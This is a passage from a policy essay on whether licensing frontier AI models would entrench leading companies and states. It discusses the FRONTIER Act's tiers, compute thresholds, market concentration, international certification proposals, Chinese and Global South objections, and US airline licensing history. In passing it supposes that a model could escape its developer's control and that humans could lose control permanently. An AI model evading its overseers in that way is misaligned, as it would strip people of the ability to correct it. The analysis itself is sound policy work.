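*Certified Safe* expects few companies to go through the process, because reaching dangerous capabilities is so expensive. In 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train. But the paper lists five major challenges, including that a computing threshold might fail to filter out safe models and that regulatory overhead could harm American innovation. It recommends research into better filters. It also calls for strict security inside the regulator to protect competition, presumably because officials who see every developer's plans could leak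 one company's secrets to another.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It divides developers of these models into three tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

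| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
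| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

The figures include affiliates, so a large company could not escape by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focused on the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, not start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

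The bill requires large developers to register but does not license them. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but no official can refuse to let it file one. The bill does license the private verifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

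Policy Gradients, a publication that supports the bill, favours this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and draws on specialists outside government. The arrangement would also ease the shortage of government experts that critics of licensing worry about. But there might be a shortage of verifiers instead. If only two or three qualified, a company entering the top tier might have to wait for one or pay whatever it charged. The bill partly addresses this by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on barriers to entry among verifiers.

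Under the FRONTIER Act, if a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the response. Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model's development, internal use or release, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Congress could attach the same tiers to a licence, but the Act gives the Secretary a veto instead, which avoids the delay that causes much of the harm to small developers.

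The tiers also leave a gap for laboratories that spend heavily but earn little. An earlier draft used revenue alone, and *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a rich laboratory with no sales could train frontier models and have no obligations. The bill fixes this for the bottom tier only. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned less than $50 million would still not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. This helps a newcomer that has investors but no customers yet, but it makes less sense as a safety rule, because an unsold model can escape its developer's control just as easily as one on the market.

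Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, while revenue measures how easily its developer can pay for compliance. A law that sets minimum thresholds for both will miss some dangerous models, and one that relies on computing power alone will impose compliance costs that some developers can't afford. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the same problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and whose operators had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would cover only systems offered to outside customers, but OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

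The FRONTIER Act counts operations from the original training run and any later modification. It also does not clearly settle whether the original run counts against a start-up that makes modest changes to an open-weight model another company trained above the threshold. If it does, the exemption for small developers is much narrower than the sponsors suggest.

Congress had not passed the bill by the beginning of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then, Democrats had won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. If the bill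 does not pass before that Congress begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and that he had not agreed to the changes. The original version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but her outline of 19 November would let them keep stricter rules. A small developer might then escape the upper federal tiers and still have to comply with several state laws.

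Exempting small developers does not necessarily win over opponents either. Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

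A computing threshold that covers only the leaders when a law takes effect will soon cover others too. The research group Epoch AI tracks models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30. A threshold ten times higher, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, only postpones the problem.

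The growth rates in *Certified Safe* show roughly how long the postponement lasts. It reports that the computing power used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and that spending on frontier training had doubled every nine months. At fourfold annual growth, computing power increases tenfold in about 20 months.

Suppose one developer trains a model at the threshold this year. Three others use a quarter as much computing power, six use a sixteenth, and twelve use a sixty-fourth. Every developer then quadruples its computing power each year. After three years, each uses 64 times as much computing power and spends 16 times as much money, so each operation costs a quarter of what it did.

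| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's training run, as a multiple of the threshold | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Developers at or above the threshold | 1 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Cost of a training run at the threshold | $100 million | $63 million | $40 million | $25 million |

The law covers one developer at first and 22 after three years, without being amended. The smallest of them spend $25 million on a training run, while the leader spends $1.6 billion. A $50 million licence, as in the earlier example, would cost the smallest developers twice as much as the training. Real developers do not grow in step, and both growth rates come from 2024, so the numbers are only illustrative. But any fixed computing threshold will cover smaller and smaller developers as long as computing keeps getting cheaper.

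Thresholds set in dollars are less vulnerable to falling computing prices. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that could reach 10^26 operations for $25 million would have only the bottom tier's duties until its spending and revenue rose. Officials could also raise the computing threshold over time, and the FRONTIER Act lets them raise its thresholds but not lower them.

Raising the threshold creates a safety problem, because a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, even if it is far behind the frontier by then. *Certified Safe* notes that algorithms have improved about as quickly as computing power has grown, so developers can reach the same capability with less computing power each year. A threshold that follows the frontier exempts small developers partly by letting them build models that once required a licence. This is acceptable if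 defences improve in time or if the main danger comes from new capabilities. But if the danger comes from particular capabilities that never become safe, the licence has to cover more and more developers.

No adjustment would exempt the leaders' closest rivals for long. If computing power grows fourfold a year and is the only difference between two developers, one six months behind the leader trains with half as much, and one a year behind trains with a quarter. A threshold low enough to cover the leader's current model will cover the rival's within months. Tiers can protect a start-up that trains small models or builds products on other companies' models, but they do much less for a challenger that wants to overtake the leaders, which must cross every threshold on the way.

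### Whether the frontier would be concentrated anyway

Some economists doubt there would be many such challengers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one supplier can serve it more cheaply than two. Korinek was also one of the two corresponding authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

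Their main reason is that training a model costs a lot, while serving one more customer costs very little. In a hypothetical market, training costs $1 billion and serving each of 100 million customers costs $10. A single company would spend $20 per customer, half of it on training. If two companies each trained a model and split the customers equally, each would spend $30 per customer. A company with more customers can therefore charge less, attract still more customers and spread its training cost further.

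Vipra and Korinek add other advantages. One company can make related models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can separately. Companies that enter early gain a lead, provided they keep spending on products and distribution. Data, chips and skilled researchers are scarce, and intellectual property law prevents competitors from using some methods. Vipra and Korinek reject the claim in the leaked Google memo of 2023 that the leading companies had no moat, at least for the most advanced models. They expect intense competition among less advanced models.

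If Vipra and Korinek are right, a licence for frontier models would restrict a market that few companies could enter anyway. They do not draw this conclusion themselves, and they want the market to stay contestable, meaning that a new company could enter if the incumbents charged too much or let quality slip. When customers have only one or two suppliers, the possibility of a new one may be their best protection. A licence that made entry harder could therefore do more damage there than in a market with fifty suppliers. Vipra and Korinek mention strategic lobbying as a way for incumbents to keep rivals out, and they expect concentration to make regulatory capture worse.

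They also think the leading companies may need to be regulated like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal access for customers as well as safety standards. Anyone who supports a safety licence because the frontier is a natural monopoly should explain why rules on price and access are not also needed.

The evidence since 2023 supports part of their argument. Training costs have risen steeply. *Certified Safe* puts the most expensive training run of 2017 at $600,000 and projected the first billion-dollar run by 2027 if the trend continued. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and only about five companies seem to have reached it. At these prices, start-ups without very rich backers could not realistically compete at the frontier even if no licence were required, contrary to the critics' picture.

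But five companies are not a monopoly, and the lead has not stayed with one of them. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader in mid-2023, and in autumn 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race. These judgements may rest on different measures, but the lead has been less secure than we would expect in a strong natural monopoly. The short gaps Amodei describes between American companies also suggest this.

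One reason may be that models lose their value so quickly. A railway company builds a line once and can use it for decades, which makes it very hard for a second railway to compete. An AI developer has to pay for training again with every generation. The cost limits how many companies can compete, but each generation gives those companies another chance to take the lead.

Models with published weights have also stayed close to the leaders, at most a few months behind by Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 estimate. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the leaders are already out of reach.

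These short gaps are the best evidence for the critics, because a modest delay can matter when rivals normally catch up in months, whereas a licence could hardly extend a lead that would last for decades without one. If a leader and a rival six months behind both wait six months for approval, the gap stays the same. But if the leader knows the process and gets its licence in three months while the rival takes nine, the gap doubles to a year. A licence might stop open-weight developers from catching up at all, depending on how the law treats published weights.

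The natural monopoly argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that licensing would destroy a crowded, open market at the frontier, but a weak reply to the narrower claim that licensing could reduce five serious competitors to two or three.

### Accepting less competition for less risk

Some supporters of licensing think losing competitors would be worth it if the licence prevented a catastrophe. They can hold this view even if the critics are right about the economics.

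Suppose a licence costs the public $50 billion a year in higher prices and slower progress, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The licence is then worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point a year. Someone who puts that chance at 5% a year would support a licence that removed more than a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would oppose even a perfect licence, because it could lower the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Much of the dispute over licensing is about how likely a disaster is, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

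The size of the disaster matters just as much. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Preventing one $1 billion accident a year would not justify a $50 billion loss from reduced competition. People who make this argument usually have far worse disasters in mind, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control.

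The Act asks verifiers to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the benefits outweigh the risk. This definition does not mention competition, so a verifier could approve every large developer's safeguards without considering whether the rules had kept others out.

It is also unclear whether having fewer developers makes AI safer. Vipra and Korinek write that competition may push companies to release models early and spend less on safety research, while a company with less competition can be more careful. But like Narayanan and Kapoor, they worry that one flawed model could fail everywhere it is used. The safety argument for concentration is therefore stronger for accidents caused by haste than for those caused by relying on one system.

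In many licensing proposals, tests and safeguards are meant to make AI safer, and having fewer competitors is an unwanted side effect. If all five leading developers have to meet the same standard, none of them gains by skipping the tests, and all five can stay in business. Supporters of such a licence have good reason to keep its cost down for challengers, because losing a competitor would not make AI safer.

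Other proposals deliberately limit the number of developers. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still develop narrow AI, and the members would share the benefits of the consortium's work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that governments would agree to this.

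The charge that licences protect OpenAI and Anthropic does not apply to the consortium, since both would have to give up frontier development. The consortium would also end the race, because it would have no competitors. But it is the most complete form of entrenchment possible. Outsiders could not build a competing model to show that the consortium had made a mistake, and members that disliked its decisions could not buy from another supplier. Howard's fear about the power of those with access to the full model applies more strongly here than to any group of licensed companies. The consortium would need much stronger outside control than a licensing agency provides, and people who doubt that governments can supervise five companies have little reason to trust them with a single laboratory that holds all this power.

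A general pause on advanced AI development would also lower risk, and it may entrench the leaders less than a licence would. Licence holders can keep moving ahead of companies that have no licence, but under a pause the leaders have to stop, and developers whose models are below the limit can use the time to catch up. The leaders could still sell their existing models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. Crowell & Moring report that the bill would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

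### Can a licence be unenforceable and also stifle competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz has pointed out a tension between the objection that governments could not enforce a licence and the objection that it would stifle competition. Critics who make both should at least say which developers they expect to obey.

Critics of licensing can answer that a licence would bind only the law-abiding, but this limits how much entrenchment they can claim. If most of the competitive pressure on the leading companies comes from cheap models that anybody can download, and a licence cannot stop people from using them, that pressure will remain. If most of it comes from other large American companies, a licence could weaken it, but the government could also enforce safety rules against those companies, because they have known owners and large data centres. A licence that suppresses more competition is likely to give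 the government more control over who builds frontier models.

However, a government can police the sale of a model much more easily than its use. A hospital or a bank won't knowingly buy from an unlicensed supplier if it could be fined or lose its insurance for doing so. A criminal can run the same model on rented computers without worrying about either. The unlicensed developer would then lose its best customers to licensed companies while the dangerous use continued, so both objections would be true of the same model.

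Mowshowitz's point is strongest for models at the frontier. Training one takes so many chips and so much money that it is hard to do secretly, and a government that can find the data centre can stop the training before there is a model to sell or steal. The point weakens as computing gets cheaper and smaller developers can reach the same capability. A licence that covers only the most expensive training runs would be easier to enforce and would affect fewer competitors. But if the threshold stays fixed while costs fall, officials will have to find more developers, and smaller ones, every year, and those that comply will be the ones least able to afford it.

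## The case that international licences would fix the ranking of states

A government can enforce a licence only within its own borders, but a model trained in one country can do harm in any other. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that national rules are not enough. But states would enter an international system from very unequal positions. The United States leads, Chinese developers are usually less than a year behind by Amodei's estimate, and most states have no frontier developer. Critics fear that an international licence would preserve this ranking.

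### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, while each state licensed its own companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. In their sketch, the state would license models trained with more than a set amount of computing power (for example, 10^24 operations), the companies that train such models, and large data centres (for example, those with more than 1,000 AI chips). A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company.

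Any state that met the standards could get a certificate, so the scheme does not limit how many states reach the frontier. But its penalties for uncertified states are severe. Certified states would refuse imports made using an uncertified state's AI, and might also refuse to sell that state chips. A carmaker in an uncertified state could lose its export markets for designing a part with a locally trained model. The easiest way to keep those markets would be to use a model from a certified state, which would often mean buying from one of the leaders.

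The proposal includes an option to make these trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certificate. This addresses a common weakness of treaties, where each member hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing offenders. It would also leave states outside the system with few trading partners except each other. Trager and colleagues say that governments might have to start with a small group of states and admit others later, in which case the later members would join under rules they had no part in writing.

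### How the rules could favour the leaders

The leaders may already have passed the threshold, since GPT-4 exceeded the one in the example more than tenfold. Their next models would need licences like everybody else's, but the developers would apply with money, staff and data gained from unlicensed models. Even if the rule contained no exemption, this would resemble grandfathering, which means exempting those already active from a new rule or giving them rights because they came first.

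The standards also give leading states an advantage, because good tests require knowledge of how developers build frontier models, and few countries have it. Those that do may not want to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider standards that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons for them. They admit that such advice might be less persuasive. A latecomer would have to trust a rival's claim that an expensive rule was needed for safety.

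AI rules already spread from a few places to many. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction it examined dealt with the same four functions in similar terms, taken from a small set of international reference points. The jurisdictions differed in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea decided which models to cover by setting a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Shared vocabulary has therefore not produced uniform law, and an international computing threshold would be unfamiliar to most of these governments.

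Voting rules could also favour the leading states. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think the AI organisation could do the same. Powerful states might refuse to join without extra influence. The seats would pass to other states as those states advanced, and the board would also need members from states without frontier developers. This is fairer than a permanent veto but somewhat circular, because a state would earn a seat by developing frontier AI under standards that the existing seat-holders had helped to set.

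Inspections might also open smaller states' laboratories to foreigners but not those of the leading states. Trager and colleagues expect the states with the most advanced companies to supervise those companies themselves, because international inspectors would probably learn technical secrets and pass them on. Smaller states that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. This service is voluntary in the basic design, but Trager and colleagues mention that some states could make inspection, by the organisation or even by a leading state, a condition of trade. They warn that this would be controversial.

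The system would cover only civilian AI, so governments could keep building models for their armed forces and intelligence services. A latecomer could in principle do the same, but it would start with much less.

Trager and colleagues do not present their design as a way to hold other states back, and it includes help for poorer members. But they observe that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in preventing AI from helping smaller actors threaten them. A latecomer state could reasonably worry about being counted among those smaller actors.

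### One latecomer's first training run

How much a latecomer would lose depends heavily on the form of the permit. On an imaginary scale of capability, the leading state's best model scores 100 and the latecomer's scores 60. Each state has one developer, which releases a new model every year. The leader gains 20 points with each model, while the latecomer gains 30 because it can learn from published research and the leader's mistakes. Officials count any model above 80 as a frontier model, so the latecomer's next training run, which would take it to 90, would be its first at the frontier.

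An international rule could be a fixed cap that forbids anyone to build a model above a certain score. It could instead require developers to get officials' approval for each frontier model before starting on the next.

| Rule | When the latecomer catches up | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | After 4 years | Both reach 180 |
| Cap at 120 | After 2 years | The leader stops at 120 after one year, and the latecomer gets there a year later |
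| Cap at 90, with existing models exempt | Never | The latecomer stops at 90, while the leader keeps its model at 100 |
| Case-by-case approval, 3 months for both | After 5 years | Both reach 180 |
| Case-by-case approval, 3 months for the leader and 12 for the latecomer | Never | The gap grows from 40 points to 50 in ten years |

The cap at 120 helps the latecomer because it stops the leader first. The cap at 90 hurts the latecomer because the leader has already passed it. To apply it equally, a government would have to make the leader withdraw a model that millions of people might be using, and an exemption would be much easier to negotiate.

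Under case-by-case approval, a three-month review for both developers sets the latecomer back by only a year, but a longer review for the latecomer can shut it out. This could happen without bias, because officials may take longer over a developer with no safety record in a country whose regulator has never handled such an application. If some of the officials come from the leading state, the latecomer will suspect bias but will still have to show them its plans.

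Real states do not improve at steady rates, and the score leaves out customers, chips and experienced staff, all of which the leader would keep under a cap. The leader could stockpile chips while it waited and pull ahead again when the cap rose. Even so, the example gives latecomers a reason to prefer a cap set above the present frontier over individual permits, and to care a great deal about who is allowed to raise the cap.

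### What Beijing objects to

China has developers close to the frontier, so it is a challenger rather than a latecomer in the sense used here, and it can respond to restrictions. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed coordination with China alongside export controls, but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked the US government to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

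Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The ministry had also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry, but that was a response to a US warning about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

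Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online went further in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which attributed the essay to business motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiang's criticism is hard to dismiss, since the essay does ask for both. But these statements are mostly about chips and American intentions, and they offer little evidence of whether China would accept a licence that applied equally to everyone.

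Beijing's own proposals, which include a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, give a better idea of what it wants. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by people at Chinese institutions, recommends a UN-centred framework in which all countries have an equal chance to develop and use AI. It describes export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes governments less willing to cooperate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the paper, also helped to write the certification proposal, so the two approaches have at least one supporter in common.

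A UN framework would suit China well, because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and would not need to rely on a board whose advanced members were mostly American allies. An equal right to develop AI would also do little to weaken its position, because it is already ahead of nearly every other country that would have the right. KPBS reports that Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. That could help those countries but also make them dependent on Chinese models instead of American ones.

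Chinese officials also treat the dangers as real. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex attacks. He wanted protection from foreign frontier models, and a strict international licence might provide it.

### States with no frontier developer

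Writers from poorer countries tend to object to something broader than licences. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania marginalised by the world economy. They describe a cycle in which investment gives a few countries and companies the best technology, the technology gives them influence over the rules, and the rules help preserve their position. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice because everybody else uses their systems.

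Participation in rule-making is uneven. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none. He argues that an institution's design is inseparable from the distribution of power. Companies and campaigners now attend many of these meetings, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still decide what goes on the agenda and what the parties commit to. A country therefore probably can't make up for its government's absence by sending campaigners.

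Countries absent when the standard is set may also find that it omits many of the dangers that concern them. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's strategy, which lists environmental damage, system failures, social problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. A licence designed to stop biological weapons and runaway AI would leave out most of these. African states would share the cost of a system built around other countries' priorities, although a biological attack would probably harm them too.

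The objection here is to having to follow rules that other people wrote, not to licences as such. A 2023 Kenyan bill would have introduced domestic licensing for AI and robotics, and Okolo and Raji report that its critics thought it narrow and hard to enforce.

An international licence probably wouldn't stop many of these states from reaching the frontier, because most are nowhere near it. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that the United States has almost half the world's data centres. The entrenchment objection is stronger for states in the middle. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers by 2023 (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, 2023). Licensing might permanently keep a country like that from a frontier it could otherwise reach in ten years.

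### Washington fears the opposite

President Trump worries that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it held back. In September he said that the country was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day he called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported.

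The two governments may have different rules in mind, since a single rule can't both preserve the American lead and destroy it. A licence that only American companies needed would slow the United States and nobody else. A worldwide cap would let China catch up, as in the example, where the cap halves the time the second state needs. Trump's fear is well founded for both of these rules. Certification backed by a chip ban could leave China further behind, so Beijing's fear is well founded for that rule.

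This makes a fair agreement harder to reach. The leading state has the most reason to refuse the terms that would reassure latecomers, such as a low cap with no exemptions. If the terms were changed to reassure the leading state, they would confirm other states' suspicion that licences would fix the current ranking.

### Why a latecomer might still want a licence

Frontier AI also poses risks to states that have no frontier developers. A criminal in one country could use a model from a second country to design a pathogen and release it in a third. If licensing made that less likely, a state would benefit even if it had never trained a frontier model. These states therefore have good reason to want frontier developers controlled, but that doesn't oblige them to accept whatever system the leading states offer. If anything, people who bear a risk they did not cause have a strong claim to a vote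 on that system.

States that don't lead in AI also have some bargaining power. Abungu and colleagues argue that states such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter a good deal to catastrophic risk, because they could host the data centres where developers train powerful models, their programmers could modify open models in dangerous ways, and developers may rely on workers there to rate a model's answers during training. A licensing system that left these states out would have gaps. Abungu and colleagues also note that developing countries influenced international rules on climate and drug patents by arguing that growth or public health came first. They consider the possibility that these countries could decide highly capable AI is essential to their development. The leaders might then have to offer them something to get their cooperation.

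Leaving AI unregulated would not make states equal either. The cycle that Okolo and Raji describe is already under way without international licences. That cycle could speed up if AI begins to do much of the work of developing AI. Suppose that in the earlier example this raises the leader's gain from 20 points a year to 40, while the latecomer still gains 30. The latecomer then falls further behind every year, and the cap at 120 becomes its only way to catch up. This reply is stronger if leads in AI tend to grow than if they tend to shrink. The small gap between American and Chinese models suggests that leads have been shrinking so far, which favours the critics, but nobody knows whether that will last.

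Leading states could also offer benefits to states that agreed not to train dangerous models, such as access to other countries' models or help building up their own industry. Trager and colleagues want their organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. A country that would never have trained a frontier model would gain from this and give up almost nothing. A country like India would give up a real chance of training one, and it would have to trust its suppliers for as long as the agreement lasted.

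That trust may be hard to win. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that in September 2025 the company barred businesses majority-owned by entities headquartered in China from using its models, wherever those businesses operate. In June 2026 US export controls shut foreign nationals out of two of Anthropic's models. Whatever the reasons, a latecomer would notice how easily a supplier or its government can withdraw access. The bargain would need guarantees that neither the supplier nor its government could cancel alone, and past treaties give latecomers some reason to doubt such promises.

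### Chip controls are a separate cause

Even without an international licence, the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and it does so openly to preserve its lead. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The earlier example can be used to separate the effect of a chip ban from that of a licence. Suppose a ban cuts the latecomer's gain from 30 points a year to 15. Without a licence, the gap widens by five points a year and the latecomer never catches up. If a licence sets a cap at 120, the latecomer draws level after four years. So the ban entrenches the leader, and the licence partly offsets that effect. If the licence instead requires slow individual approvals, it leaves the latecomer worse off than the ban alone would.

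The World Internet Conference report says that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may hurt the countries that impose them. If that is true, the controls can't be holding China back by much, which weakens the Chinese case against chip controls. They can still do political damage, because a government that believes its rival is trying to cripple its industry is unlikely to let in the rival's inspectors.

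Many proposals, including Amodei's, combine new rules for developers with chip controls, which weakens the replies in defence of licensing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question in Beijing is what cooperation would consist of if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. A defender can say that the leading state needs a comfortable lead before it can slow down and be careful. That may be sound advice for that state, but it makes preserving the ranking of states part of the plan.

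The certification scheme has the same difficulty. Trager and colleagues say that a state would probably need a certificate to import AI chips, but that a certificate would not be enough, since governments already weigh other things when they decide on exports. A latecomer could adopt every standard, open its laboratories to inspectors and still not get the chips. The leaders could remove that doubt by promising chips to every certified state, but then, if China earned a certificate, the United States would have to sell it the chips that Amodei wants to withhold.

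## Licences that limited entry: airlines, hospitals and occupations

Arguments about AI licences rest mostly on theory, but governments have licensed other industries for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. Much depends on what an applicant has to prove. Any number of applicants can pass a test of safety, which requires each to show that it can do the work without unacceptable danger. A test of need requires an applicant to show that the public needs another supplier, so a company can fail without doing anything wrong, because its competitors entered the market first.

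### Forty years without a new national airline

In the early 1930s many small American airlines competed for passengers and subsidised mail contracts. Officials and airline executives complained of "destructive competition", and a 1935 federal report called it folly to let half a dozen airlines scrape by on traffic that could support one good service. Borenstein and Rose (2014) write in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that the industry then won protective regulation. Congress's *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required airlines to have a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board issued these certificates and also controlled fares, subsidies and mergers. Safety became the job of what is now the Federal Aviation Administration.

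Airlines already in business received certificates for the routes they flew. Sixteen of them were "trunk" carriers, which ran the national network. The Board set such strict requirements for newcomers that it admitted no new trunk carrier between 1938 and 1978, and mergers reduced the sixteen to eleven. Over the same period passenger traffic grew by at least 14% a year, or more than a hundredfold in total. The number of airlines should have risen if the Board had been matching it to the public's need for flights.

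Under political pressure, the Board did admit some smaller "local service" carriers during and after the Second World War. It restricted most of them to feeder routes where they would not compete with the trunk carriers, and the local service carriers still had less than 10% of domestic traffic in 1978.

Applicants for new routes often had to compete with one another as well as with the incumbents. In *State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, Judge Clark describes a proceeding in which the Board considered about 45 applications from 25 companies, covering all or part of some 14 south-eastern states. The Board gave a certificate to Piedmont Aviation but not to State Airlines, which asked the court to review the decision. The Civil Aeronautics Journal (1940) lists some typical early rulings. The Board's predecessor let Northwest Airlines fly from Minneapolis–St Paul to Duluth, refused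 permission for other routes in the region, and denied Condor Air Lines a grandfather certificate for a Californian route.

Incumbents could block applications because the Board treated harm to them as a reason to refuse. Borenstein and Rose explain that a trunk carrier wishing to join a route had to show that it would not hurt the airline already there. This is very hard to prove, since a new airline will usually take some passengers from the old one. Airlines could also contest the Board's decisions in court. In the Second Circuit's *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959), Eastern Air Lines challenged a proceeding in which the Board had found that the Chicago–Miami market could "support three carriers on an economic basis". The finding concerned the size of the market, not whether the third airline could fly safely.

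By 1958 a single airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the country's 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together had that much on another 57. Fares were high too. The Board didn't control routes within California, where Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 1965. The cheapest fare from Boston to Washington, a route the Board did control and only 59 miles longer, was $24.65. The Board set fares as well as limiting entry, so the difference was not all due to its licences.

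The protected airlines did not make unusually high profits. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and by the early 1970s their planes were less than half full on average. Part of the gain from protection went to employees, whose pay was perhaps 10 to 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. An AI developer's losses therefore do not show that a licence is failing to protect it, because the company may be spending all the gain on chips and researchers.

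### What happened when the test of need ended

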